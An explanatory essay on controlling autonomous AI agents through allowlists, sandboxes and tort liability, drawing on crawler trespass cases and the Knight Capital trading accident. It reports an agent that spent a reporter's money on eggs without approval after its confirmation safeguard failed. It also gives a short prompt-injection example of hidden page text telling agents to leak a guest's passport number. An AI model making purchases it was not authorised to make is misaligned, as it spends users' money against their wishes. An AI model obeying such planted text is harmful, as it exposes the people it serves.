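# Permission models for autonomous AI agents: lists of allowed actions and liability for harm

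## Permission in advance or payment after harm

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through software to pursue a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents book travel, buy groceries, write and run code, and move data between accounts, often on computers that belong to somebody else. There are two ways to decide what an agent may do on those computers. With permission in advance, someone lists the actions the agent may take, and software or law rules out the rest. With payment after harm, the agent is free to act under a general duty not to interfere with others, and a court orders somebody to pay or to stop if damage follows. Computer security has relied mainly on permission in advance, while tort law, under which people sue for civil wrongs such as careless driving, relies mainly on payment after harm. Most working arrangements for agents mix the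 two.

### A rebooking errand

A traveller has a Friday ticket to Boston, but her meeting moves to Thursday afternoon. She asks an agent to change the flight through her airline account. She is the *user*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that develops or runs the agent is the *operator*. The airline is the *host*, the third party whose account system, data or computers the agent accesses.

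Permission in advance would usually be given through an *allowlist*, a list of permitted actions, destinations or resources, with everything else refused. Hers might let the agent open the airline's site, read the booking, search Thursday's flights and change the ticket for up to $150 extra. If the agent misreads a page and tries to cancel the return leg, the software blocks it and nobody loses anything. But the list also blocks actions that would help her. The agent cannot write to the hotel to move her room, or look at another airline if Thursday's flights are full. The agent can also make mistakes using only permitted actions, such as booking the Thursday evening flight, hours after the meeting.

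Under a general duty, the agent could move the hotel booking and try the rival airline, but it could also cancel the return flight by mistake. Someone would then have to work out how much the mistake cost, whose carelessness caused it and who can pay. The traveller may lose the price of a fare. The airline could lose more if, for example, the agent holds seats on six flights while it compares them, or repeats a failed search until the site slows down for other customers.

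Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy paper on harm by agents, describes how an experimental OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs in February 2025. The reporter, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post, had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it his payment details, but he had never approved a purchase. OpenAI had built in a safeguard that should have made the agent ask before any irreversible step, such as a payment. This permission system failed, so the question became who was liable for Fowler's loss.

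Security engineers distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who a party is, from *authorisation*, which determines what that party may do. A grocery site can use Fowler's password to confirm that the account is his, but not to learn what he has allowed his agent to buy. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program or person gets only the access its task needs, so Fowler's agent would have had a login that could fill a basket but not pay.

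A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts a program's access to files, networks and other systems, whatever the program tries to do. It can limit the harm from *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text in a web page, message or file as data but obeys it as an instruction. For example, a hotel page could contain hidden text telling visiting agents to send the guest's passport number to a stranger. Even an agent trying to help the guest might comply, but a sandbox that blocks traffic to unknown addresses would stop the number from leaving the machine.

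### Four authors of a list

The traveller's allowlist is only one of several that apply to her errand. Users, operators, hosts and legislatures all write lists, each for their own reasons.

If her ticket is with American Airlines, the host's list forbids something she has allowed her agent to do. American Airlines (2026) requires customers, in website terms effective from 1 January 2026, to confirm that they are not using any outside AI tool unless its provider has the airline's express written permission. The ban covers even tools that make or manage "otherwise legitimate bookings". Only the member or, with the member's permission, a family member or colleague may log in with the member's password. An agent could therefore do exactly what the traveller wants and still break the host's rules. The terms also assign liability. Where the airline has authorised a tool, the customer assumes all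 responsibility for what the tool does on her behalf. A company that books, or helps to book, in breach of the terms owes $500 each time, but individuals are exempt from that charge.

An airline may forbid legitimate bookings partly to protect its revenue. American Airlines had already banned "automated reshopping" (using software to rebook the same passenger on the same itinerary when the fare drops) in May 2023. The Points Guy's *Uh oh* (2023), a travel site's report on the change, noted that the airline seemingly still let customers do this by telephone, ticket by ticket. The airline loses the same amount on each ticket either way, but software makes it practical to claim the difference every time. Aviation Week reports that airlines also fear that agents controlling shopping and booking will reduce their influence over pricing, loyalty and the customer relationship. A ban on a host's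 list is therefore weak evidence that the banned act does damage a court would recognise.

An operator has to write one list of allowed actions for users with very different errands, and it also has its own interests to protect. OpenAI's confirmation step, for example, protected users from surprise purchases and OpenAI from complaints. A legislature can forbid an action even when the user, operator and host would all agree to it. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives two examples of legal rules for older technologies: dairies must pasteurise milk, and trucks carrying explosives must stay out of tunnels.

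| Author | A possible entry for the rebooking errand | Usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| User | Change the flight if it costs under $150 more | Agent settings, a spending limit on a card |
| Operator | Ask the user before any payment | Software around the AI model |
| Host | No outside AI tool without written permission | Blocking, cancellation, a lawsuit |
| Legislature | No access to a computer without authorisation | Civil suits and prosecution |

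The entry for the legislature describes two real statutes that prohibit unauthorised access to computers. The federal one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and California has its own, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). These statutes give legal force to someone's list of permissions, and when the account holder allows an action that the host forbids, the dispute is over whose list counts. An agent that obeyed all four lists could take only the actions that appear on every one, and in this traveller's case no action does.

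### Property rules and liability rules

A host that wants to keep an agent out, or to recover its losses, eventually needs a court. The remedies a court can offer depend on a distinction that Calabresi and Melamed (1972) draw in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. They start with entitlements. When two people want incompatible things, the state has to decide which of them is entitled to prevail, since otherwise the stronger will. It then has to choose how to protect that entitlement.

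Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants an entitlement must first get the owner's consent, at a price the owner accepts. A court can enforce this with an injunction, an order to stop. A *liability rule* lets others take or damage what someone owns without consent if they pay an amount set by the state, even if the owner would have asked for more. Some entitlements are inalienable, meaning that even a willing buyer and seller may not trade them.

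Calabresi and Melamed argue that the law does not always require consent, even though consent seems more respectful, because bargaining for it can be too difficult. Suppose 1,000 owners of neighbouring plots each value their plot at $8,000, and a town's 100,000 residents would each pay $100 for a park on the site. The land is worth $8m to its owners and $10m to the town, yet the sale may fail because each owner can hold out for a larger share of the $2m surplus. Compulsory purchase at a price set by the state gets the park built. The problem is worse with accidents, since a driver cannot negotiate with every pedestrian he might hit before he leaves home.

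Liability rules also have a drawback, because the official price can be wrong. A plot that would sell for $10,000 may be worth $12,000 to an owner who grew up there. That is also why the law does not simply charge a thief the price of what he stole. His willingness to pay a court's estimate does not show that he values the thing more than its owner did. He also could have asked the owner first because, unlike the driver, he knew whom he would take from.

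An agent can resemble either of them. When it logs into an airline account, its operator knows whose system it is entering and could have asked permission, which favours a property rule. When a fault in the agent corrupts a database or overloads a server that it reached by following links, nobody could have identified the victim beforehand, so a liability rule fits better. One errand can include both situations. An agent that compares prices on 200 sites falls in between, because its operator knows the hosts but negotiating with all of them would cost more than the errand is worth. Holding out is less of a problem there than in the story of the park, because the agent can skip a site that refuses. It becomes serious when the user has no alternative, as with a ticket that only one airline can change.

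Pollution gave Calabresi and Melamed their fullest illustration, with four possible rules between a factory and its neighbour. Carried over to agents, they run as follows:

- The host may obtain an order to keep the agent out.
- The agent may enter, and its side pays for any damage.
- The agent may enter freely, and a host that objects has to pay it to stay away.
- The host may exclude the agent but has to compensate the people who lose by the exclusion.

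Calabresi and Melamed remark that legal writers had overlooked that last rule, because courts are poorly placed to work out who benefits and to divide the cost among them. A legislature could adopt it, and an airline would then keep its right to bar agents but would have to pay travellers for the inconvenience.

They recommend liability rules where bargaining is expensive and nobody knows which side can avoid the harm more cheaply. With agents, it is unclear whether it would be cheaper for the operator to add a check before each action or for the host to cap the number of requests from any one visitor. American Airlines has tried to create a property rule by contract. Paying its $500 charge for using an unauthorised tool does not buy permission, because the airline reserves all its other remedies. Hosts without a contract have turned to other claims, including trespass to chattels, the tort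 of interfering with another's movable property, which courts have applied to computers.

### Rules and standards

An agent changing a user's flight could be bound by "no fare change above $150" or by "take reasonable care with the user's money." The first is a rule, whose content is set before anyone acts, while the second is a standard, which a judge or other decision-maker fills in afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically take more work to create, but standards take more work to interpret, both for the person deciding how to act and for the court that later judges the act. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do.

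Rules therefore work better when actions are frequent, because drafting is done once, while interpretation is repeated for each action. This favours rules for an agent that takes a million actions a year, but such an agent also encounters situations that no drafter foresaw. In those situations, a rule will forbid harmless actions and permit harmful ones, as the traveller's list did when it blocked the message to the hotel and allowed the evening flight.

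Allowlists are rules that apply before the act, and the duty to take care is a standard that courts apply after it. But rules can also apply afterwards, as the airline's $500 charge does after a breach, and a person can apply a standard in advance by reviewing each proposed booking and asking whether it makes sense. An argument for clear rules therefore does not by itself support permission in advance.

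### Four conditions for liability

Liability has two main forms, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguishes by what a victim has to show. Under *strict liability* the injurer pays for any accident he causes, while under *negligence* he pays only if he took less care than the courts require.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and direct regulation of conduct: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer. Regulation here means any requirement that applies whether or not harm occurs, which would include a compulsory allowlist.

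One reason to favour liability over advance permission for agents is that operators and hosts usually know more about the risks than a public authority does. An operator can measure how often its agent fails, and a host knows what an outage would cost it, while the authority would have to learn both from them. The authority can know more about rare failures, because it can collect reports from many operators when no single company has seen more than one.

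Liability also tends to cost less to administer. Shavell (2012) argues that negligence is inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation because a court examines the injurer's conduct only when harm has happened, whereas a regulator has to check compliance all the time. The saving is smaller for agents than for factories, though, since software can check an action against a list at almost no expense.

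Liability works less well when a company could not pay for all the harm it causes or might escape being sued, because a company that does not expect to pay in full has too little reason to be careful. Shavell concludes that the law's current mix of liability and direct limits is broadly sensible, because the risks behind ordinary lawsuits are mostly the kind that liability handles well, while serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct limits. Agents are hard to place in either group because the same product can buy the wrong eggs or destroy a company's records.

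### A worked comparison

To illustrate these conditions with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year on hosts' systems. One in 200,000 causes a $400,000 loss, so hosts can expect five such losses a year, or $2m of harm. Each action is worth $3 to the people it serves.

The operator could run an automatic check before every action. The check costs $0.50 an action, or $500,000 a year, and prevents 90% of the harm, which saves $1.8m. The net gain is $1.3m. Alternatively, an allowlist could prevent all the harm but block 30% of the actions. That saves $2m but loses 300,000 actions worth $900,000, for a net gain of $1.1m.

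| Arrangement | Cost of the precaution | Harm that remains | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $0 | $2.0m | $0 |
| Check on every action | $0.5m | $0.2m | $1.3m |
| Allowlist | $0.9m | $0 | $1.1m |

An operator that pays for all harm will buy the check without being required to. It spends $500,000 with the check and faces $200,000 in expected damages, a total of $700,000, compared with $2m if it does nothing. If it also bears the value of blocked actions through lost fees, the allowlist costs it $900,000, so it prefers the check. Liability then leads to the better result without a regulator needing to know any of these figures.

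A negligence rule would lead to the same precaution if the courts treated the check as reasonable care, but hosts would bear the remaining $200,000 in harm. Shavell points out that a careful injurer also does too much of the risky activity under this rule, because he doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Each checked action here costs society 70 cents: 50 cents for the check and 20 cents in expected harm. The operator pays only the 50 cents, so it would run an action worth 60 cents even though the action costs society more than that. This doesn't change the totals here because every action is worth $3.

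#### Operators who cannot pay, and harm that nobody traces

Suppose the operator can pay only $50,000 an incident. Its expected damages without the check fall from $2m to $250,000 a year. The check would save it 90% of that, or $225,000, but costs $500,000, so the operator does not buy it. If the operator can pay in full but hosts trace only one incident in five back to it, its expected damages are $400,000 and the check saves it $360,000, which is still less than the check costs. In both cases the hosts suffer the full $2m of harm, and liability prevents none of it. The check would be worth buying if the operator could pay at least about $111,000 an incident and hosts traced every incident, or if it could pay in full and hosts traced at least about 28% of incidents.

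Economists call an injurer who cannot pay *judgment-proof*. In his 2002 discussion paper, Shavell notes that the problem also affects rich companies if their activities could cause enormous losses, and that it most weakens the motive to guard against the very worst outcomes. The owner of a nuclear plant who could never pay for a ruptured core has little financial reason to add a second concrete shell. Owners can worsen the problem by moving assets into a holding company. Shavell's remedies include liability for a solvent party with some control over the injurer, insurance regulation, minimum asset requirements, direct regulation of conduct, and criminal penalties. A minimum asset requirement would also exclude a small operator whose agent does much good and little damage. Fines do not solve the problem, because a company without money cannot pay them either.

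Harm can go untraced because an agent working through a customer's account may look like the customer in the host's records. The standard correction is to raise damages in the cases that do reach court. Shavell shows that if the chance of being held liable is *q* and the harm is *h*, damages of *h*/*q* bring the expected payment back to *h*. If one incident in five is traced, damages for a $400,000 loss would be $2m. An operator that could only just pay $400,000 could not pay $2m, so raising damages would not fully correct for the untraced cases.

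Even when the agent is identified, the victim may not be paid. Haykel describes the obstacles in American courts: responsibility may be spread over a developer, a company that deploys the agent and the user, the harm often must have been foreseeable, and there is no settled standard of care for agents. The victim's own mistakes can also prevent recovery. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault can recover nothing, and 33 states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. Fowler had logged the agent in, which might count as fault. In the example, each of these obstacles lowers *q*.

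An allowlist enforced by software works regardless of the operator's wealth and without tracing anyone, and in the example it still gains $1.1m. But somebody has to impose it, and the operator that declined to spend $500,000 on a check will not voluntarily give up $900,000 of business. A host has reason to impose a list, but it would block too much. It suffers the $2m of harm and, unless the agent brings it business, gets none of the $3m that the actions are worth, so it does best by allowing nothing. Only someone who weighed both the harm and the value of the actions would choose to block 30% of them.

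#### What the ranking depends on

The check comes out $200,000 ahead of the allowlist, but modest changes to the assumptions would reverse that. The allowlist would do better if it blocked fewer than about 23% of actions, or if the check caught less than 80% of the harm or cost more than $0.70 an action. Because the allowlist prevents all the harm and the check does not, the allowlist would also do better if losses exceeded $800,000 an incident. The example also assumes five separate losses a year. An agent that repeats one error faster than people can respond would combine these into a single large loss, which is the kind an operator is least able to pay.

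The table omits legal costs. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives. Under strict liability, the operator in the example pays out $200,000 a year even with the check in place, so lawyers and courts would take at least another $200,000, enough to erase the check's advantage. The allowlist also has costs that the example sets to zero, since someone has to write it and revise it whenever a host changes its site.

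A fully liable operator's choice of precaution depends on who receives the $3. If the operator earns only $1 of it and users keep the rest, the allowlist costs the operator $300,000 in lost fees, while the check and the remaining damages cost it $700,000. The operator would then choose the allowlist and block 300,000 useful actions. Full liability leads to the better precaution only when the party that pays for the harm also bears the loss of the benefits.

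The result depends most on how well a list separates dangerous actions from safe ones. The 30% list is crude. Suppose most of the danger lies in a few kinds of action, such as deleting records or sending large payments, and a narrower list that blocks only those, 5% of the total, prevents 80% of the harm. This list saves $1.6m and gives up $150,000, for a net gain of $1.45m, more than either of the other precautions. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) reaches a similar view with a more general model. Because regulators lack information and injurers don't pay for all the harm they cause, neither method is always better, and using both is generally an advantage. With the narrow list in force, hosts can expect one $400,000 loss a year from the remaining 950,000 actions. The check would cost $475,000 and prevent $360,000 of that loss, so an operator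 liable in full would do better to skip the check and pay for the harm.

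## Web crawlers and the tort of trespass to chattels

Long before AI agents existed, courts had to choose between requiring permission in advance and requiring payment after harm in cases about web crawlers. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and crawler operators rarely ask each website's owner first. In the late 1990s, American companies that wanted to keep automated programs off their websites began to sue for trespass to chattels, an old tort covering movable property.

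### Entering land and touching a chattel

To win a claim for trespass to chattels, the owner of a movable thing must prove that someone intentionally interfered with it without authorisation and that the interference caused harm. A landowner, by contrast, can sue anyone who walks across his field, even if the walker damages nothing. American courts usually take their definition of harm from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. The interference must reduce the thing's condition, quality or value, deprive the owner of its use for a substantial time, or injure some other legally protected interest. Someone who sits in a stranger's car and leaves it as he found it is therefore not liable.

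The Restatement explains the difference by the owner's right to use reasonable force against even harmless interference. He can pull the man out of the car, so he doesn't need a court. A computer's owner can similarly block a visitor, but this is harder when the visitor can return under another address.

### eBay and the auction crawler

In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied trespass to chattels to a crawler even though no one could show that it had slowed eBay's systems. Bidder's Edge let shoppers search more than 100 auction sites at once, and about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay.

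In April 1999 eBay gave Bidder's Edge oral permission to crawl its site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query the site only when a shopper ran a search, which would have reduced the load, but Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually so that searches ran faster and it could alert shoppers to changes. Bidder's Edge stopped crawling when eBay asked, but resumed that November after learning that rival aggregators were listing eBay's auctions. eBay again offered a licence, but they still could not agree on terms. eBay then blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge evaded the blocks by sending its requests through proxy servers, intermediary computers that hid where the requests came from.

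Both sides accepted that the crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, at a time when eBay's users ran about 10 million searches a day. They disagreed slightly about its share of the load:

| | eBay's estimate | Bidder's Edge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | up to 1.53% | no more than 1.11% |
| Share of data transferred | up to 1.10% | no more than 0.70% |

eBay put its damages at between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months. It had calculated this by charging Bidder's Edge a proportional share of what the whole system cost to run. Judge Whyte did not accept the method, because California law compensates for actual harm and eBay had not shown that the crawler made it spend anything extra. Nor could eBay match any outage to the crawler's visits. It blamed Bidder's Edge for that, since the company had wiped server logs shortly after eBay sued. The judge left that dispute for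 a fuller hearing.

eBay compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check the prices. Whyte replied that these robots would make up fewer than two in every hundred customers, and that the other customers would neither see them nor be disturbed by them. He was persuaded instead by the prospect of imitation. If he let Bidder's Edge continue, other aggregators would do the same, and together they could slow eBay's system or crash it.

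One of eBay's experts asked what would happen if 30 or 40 similar companies appeared. If each sent requests equal to 1.53% of eBay's existing traffic, 40 crawlers would add about 61%, a serious load. Another expert thought that "only a few more" would overwhelm eBay. That is doubtful, since five more would have added less than 8%, and the opinion gives no figure for eBay's spare capacity.

In May 2000, Whyte issued a preliminary injunction barring Bidder's Edge from copying the auction database with automated programs unless it had eBay's written authorisation. He reasoned that without an injunction, a trespasser could take a "compulsory license" for as long as it could keep the lawsuit going. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, he refused to let Bidder's Edge turn the property rule protecting eBay into a liability rule. Bidder's Edge said that losing eBay's listings would cut its value from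 $80m to $70m, and Whyte required eBay to post a $2m bond in case the injunction proved wrong. He also suspected that eBay had sued partly to strengthen its position in the licence negotiations.

### Intel and the unwanted emails

Three years later, the Supreme Court of California limited this reasoning in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months criticising the company's employment practices, each to as many as 35,000 employee addresses. He removed anyone who asked to leave the list, but he switched between sending computers to evade Intel's blocks and sent another mailing after Intel demanded in writing that he stop. He had not breached Intel's security, and Intel had no evidence that the emails slowed its computers. The trial court still ordered him to stop, but the Supreme Court reversed that order by four votes to three.

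In Intel v. Hamidi, the majority held that an owner must show actual or threatened harm to the computer or to the owner's rights in it. Employees had lost time reading Hamidi's emails, but the majority reasoned that this did not injure Intel's computers, just as an upsetting letter does not injure a mailbox. It also declined to count the time Intel's technicians had spent trying to block him, because any plaintiff could then create the required injury by taking steps to prevent it.

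Intel relied on Whyte's statement that even a small use of eBay's capacity deprived eBay of that capacity. The majority said that this statement, taken alone, was not the law in California, and read Whyte's decision as resting on the threat of imitation. It contrasted two other crawler cases. In *Register.com v. Verio*, the plaintiff could not measure the load, but a court accepted an officer's prediction that every internet business would copy Verio if Verio won. In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, the claim failed because the load was very small and the court did not expect many imitators. Intel had shown neither a slowdown nor a likelihood that others would do what Hamidi had done.

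#### The owner's right to exclude

Justice Brown, dissenting, argued that ownership includes the right to keep people out whether or not they do damage. For example, a person may not sleep in a neighbour's car without permission, even if he does not damage it. She also thought Intel had suffered a real loss. If employees received 200,000 messages and took six seconds to deal with each, they lost about 333 hours.

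The hardest point for the majority to answer was her argument that its rule penalised Intel for being careful. Intel had paid for extra capacity so that surges of mail would not slow its system. Had it bought less and suffered a crash, it could have sued successfully. Justice Mosk added that the law denies a remedy for harmless interference because owners can normally protect their property themselves, but Intel had tried and failed. Hamidi had no right to send the emails and Intel was free to block them all, so whether they got through depended on whether he was better at evading blocks than Intel was at imposing them.

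The majority was more worried about how a right to exclude would affect everyone else. Richard Epstein, a law professor writing for industry groups, had urged the court to treat servers like land. He expected owners to admit most visitors, because owners gain from open access, and to negotiate licences with the rest. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, objected that hundreds of millions of users would need advance permission from everyone they wanted to contact and from the owner of every server that carried their messages. The court left the choice to the legislature. The eBay dispute casts some doubt on Epstein's prediction, since two companies that knew each other and had strong reasons to make a deal still failed to agree on a licence.

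### The host's published list

eBay had also published a notice to crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which many websites still use. Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, and Koster (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set it out as a formal internet standard with several co-authors. The file sits at the top level of a site, where any visitor can read it. A simple one might contain:

```
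User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/help/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The rules under the asterisk apply to any crawler the file does not name. Such a crawler should stay out of the members' pages but may read the help pages inside them, because the longest matching rule prevails. ExampleBot has its own group of rules and should stay out of the whole site. If no rule matches an address, the crawler may visit it. This default is the reverse of an allowlist's, although a host can make robots.txt work as an allowlist by disallowing everything and then listing exceptions.

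Nothing in robots.txt stops a crawler from ignoring it. Koster's standard states that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. Each crawler supplies its own name, so one that is banned by name could evade the ban by using another. Hosts that want to control access need a login or some other barrier, and listing a private page in robots.txt reveals where it is. The rules are also too coarse for many of the tasks agents perform. An airline can use them to discourage visits to its booking page, but not to permit one booking while forbidding an agent to hold seats on six flights.

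Web crawlers' compliance with robots.txt began as a custom. In 1997, before the Bidder's Edge site opened, its co-founder wrote that well-behaved robots were still expected to check the file. Yahoo, Google, Excite and AltaVista all appeared to respect it in 2000.

The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, alleging that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, ignored its robots.txt instructions. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. A federal court in New York dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to "keep off the grass". Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt. Judge Stein refused because the amendment would be futile, in an order reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the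 World's *Judge Stein on robots.txt* (2025).

Hosts have had more success with active barriers. In *Reddit v. SerpApi*, Reddit relied on SearchGuard, a Google system that screens out automated searches. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to install the barrier, even without approving the particular technology.

The grass-sign comparison leaves open what robots.txt means in a trespass case, because a sign that cannot keep anyone off a lawn still tells visitors that the owner objects. Whyte used eBay's notices this way, as evidence that the crawler had no authorisation, and looked for harm separately. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2025) treats the trespass question as still open and reports that a search of a large database of American cases found only 17 results for robots.txt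 or robot exclusion.

### Harm when nothing slows down

Most disputes over AI crawlers are about the value of the data, but trespass to chattels protects the machine that holds it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the social network X accused Bright Data of collecting and reselling posts. A federal court in California dismissed the complaint in May 2024. The law firm Skadden (2024) explains that the court held that federal copyright law overrode X's attempt to ban scraping through its terms of use. X then added allegations that the scraping had caused glitches and forced it to buy more server capacity. According to internetcases' *X can claim trespass to chattel in data scraping case*, the court let the claims about servers proceed that November but again rejected those about copying and resale.

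Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2025 for trespass to chattels and four other wrongs, but did not allege copyright infringement. According to ZwillGen, a law firm that follows scraping cases, the harms Reddit alleges include reduced server capacity. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were in substance copyright claims. Crowell & Moring report that a federal judge disagreed and returned the case to state court in March 2026. The Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that the two companies argued the copyright question again in August before a San Francisco judge.

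The alleged load on Reddit's servers looks small. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, gives a figure of 100,000 bot visits, about as many as Bidder's Edge made in a day. If Reddit cannot show that these visits impaired its servers, its remaining argument under *Hamidi* is that other crawlers will follow.

*In the Mood to Exclude* (Atkinson, 2025) would drop the requirement that servers be impaired. Atkinson argues that a website owner has a right to exclude, and that a scraper should be liable if it deliberately gets round reasonable technical barriers and makes the website less valuable. This would answer Mosk's complaint about owners whose defences fail, and it would spare visitors from liability if they never met a barrier. Its weakness is the test of value, because a price-comparison agent can make a shop's website less valuable simply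 by finding a cheaper shop, which is a benefit of competition.

An agent can also cause harm that this tort does not cover. If the traveller's agent holds six seats and the airline turns away five other customers, the airline loses sales, but its computers have recorded the holds as designed. Under *Hamidi*, those lost sales would not support a trespass claim, just as the time Intel's employees spent reading email did not. The airline would have to sue for breach of contract or find another tort. In 2026, the federal appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* ruled only on the computer-access statutes and left tort claims against an agent's developer undecided.

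### Adding up small loads

An agent carrying out a user's request is closer to the access eBay was willing to license than to the crawling it sued over, because the agent queries a site only when a user wants something. But a person comparing fares might open ten pages, while an agent can open hundreds with almost no effort from its user. Many agents together could overload a site even if each visit is harmless on its own.

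Suppose a site can serve 1,000 requests a second and its ordinary customers send 800. Forty operators then run agents, and each operator's agents add 6 requests a second, which raises the load to 1,040 and slows the site. Any one operator can truthfully say that the site would have been overloaded without its agents, because the load would still have been 1,034. If a court considers each operator alone, the host may be unable to prove that any of them caused the slowdown.

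Whyte's approach avoids this problem by letting the host stop the first operator before the others arrive. But it also excludes operators who would never have done harm, since the site has room for 33 of them. *Hamidi* excludes fewer of these operators because it requires evidence that imitators are likely. Such evidence should be easier to find for agents than for a former employee with a grievance, because operators sell the same service to many users and compete to match one another's features.

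A liability rule could instead make each operator pay a share of the cost of expanding the site. If the extra capacity cost $80,000 a year and there were 40 operators, each would owe $2,000. This is fairer than the bill eBay presented, because it covers only spending that the agents caused. Yet few hosts would bring 40 lawsuits for $2,000 each. Brown cited a California case from 1904 with the same difficulty. A man had permission to cross his neighbour's land if he shut the gates, but he kept leaving them open. The court approved an injunction although the neighbour had alleged no actual damage, partly because each incident would have been worth less than the cost of suing over it.

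The least disruptive solution in the example is to limit each operator to 5 requests a second, which would bring the total down to 1,000 without excluding anyone. The host can enforce that limit only if it can tell which requests belong to which operator. eBay could not reliably identify the requests of even a single company, despite blocking 169 addresses.

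## Automated trading and limits that act before an order is sent

A cap on requests per second takes effect before anyone suffers harm, whereas a lawsuit takes months or years. This difference matters most where software acts quickly, as on stock exchanges. In 2012 a faulty trading program at one American firm lost about $10m a minute for 45 minutes. The program followed fixed instructions and was not an AI agent, but it did harm faster than its operators could respond. American regulators already required brokers, the firms that place orders on exchanges, to check orders before sending them, but this firm had not built the checks that would have stopped the fault.

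### The accident at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost money in an accident on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the accident. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

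The code was part of Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

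In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5bn of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold $3.15bn more than it owned in the other 74. It lost more than $460m on these positions.

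From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account held trades from several sources and they could not quickly tell which was responsible. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

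Most of the loss fell on Knight's shareholders. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that, without urgent action, the crisis would have threatened its ability to operate. On 6 August a group of financial firms paid $400m for shares convertible into about 267m ordinary shares. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2012) lists 97.8m ordinary shares before the rescue, so conversion would leave the old shareholders with about 27% of the company. Some other traders got worse prices because of Knight's orders, and some got better ones. Knight later paid a $12m penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The money went to the US Treasury, not to the traders who had lost.

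### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. Only registered brokers can be members of an exchange, but some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, without any check on the way. By one estimate in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the document that adopted the rule, this "naked" access accounted for 38% of US stock trading. The rule ended the practice. Brokers must now have automated controls, reasonably designed to reject three kinds of order before they reach the exchange:

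- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside reasonable bounds, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to duplicate earlier ones

A price check would catch a person who meant to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but typed 2 shares at $2,000. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot rely on a customer's promise to stay within a limit. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a spending limit in software that the agent cannot change.

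Several firms argued that exchanges should run the checks, because an exchange would treat everyone's orders alike. The SEC agreed that checks by exchanges were useful but left the main responsibility with brokers. It also rejected a proposal to count only completed trades towards a credit limit. A fast program can send far more orders than its owner can afford before any completed trades are counted, so brokers must count orders when they send them. Since some trading strategies involve cancelling most orders, a broker may count unfilled orders at less than their full value if it can show how many are likely to be filled.

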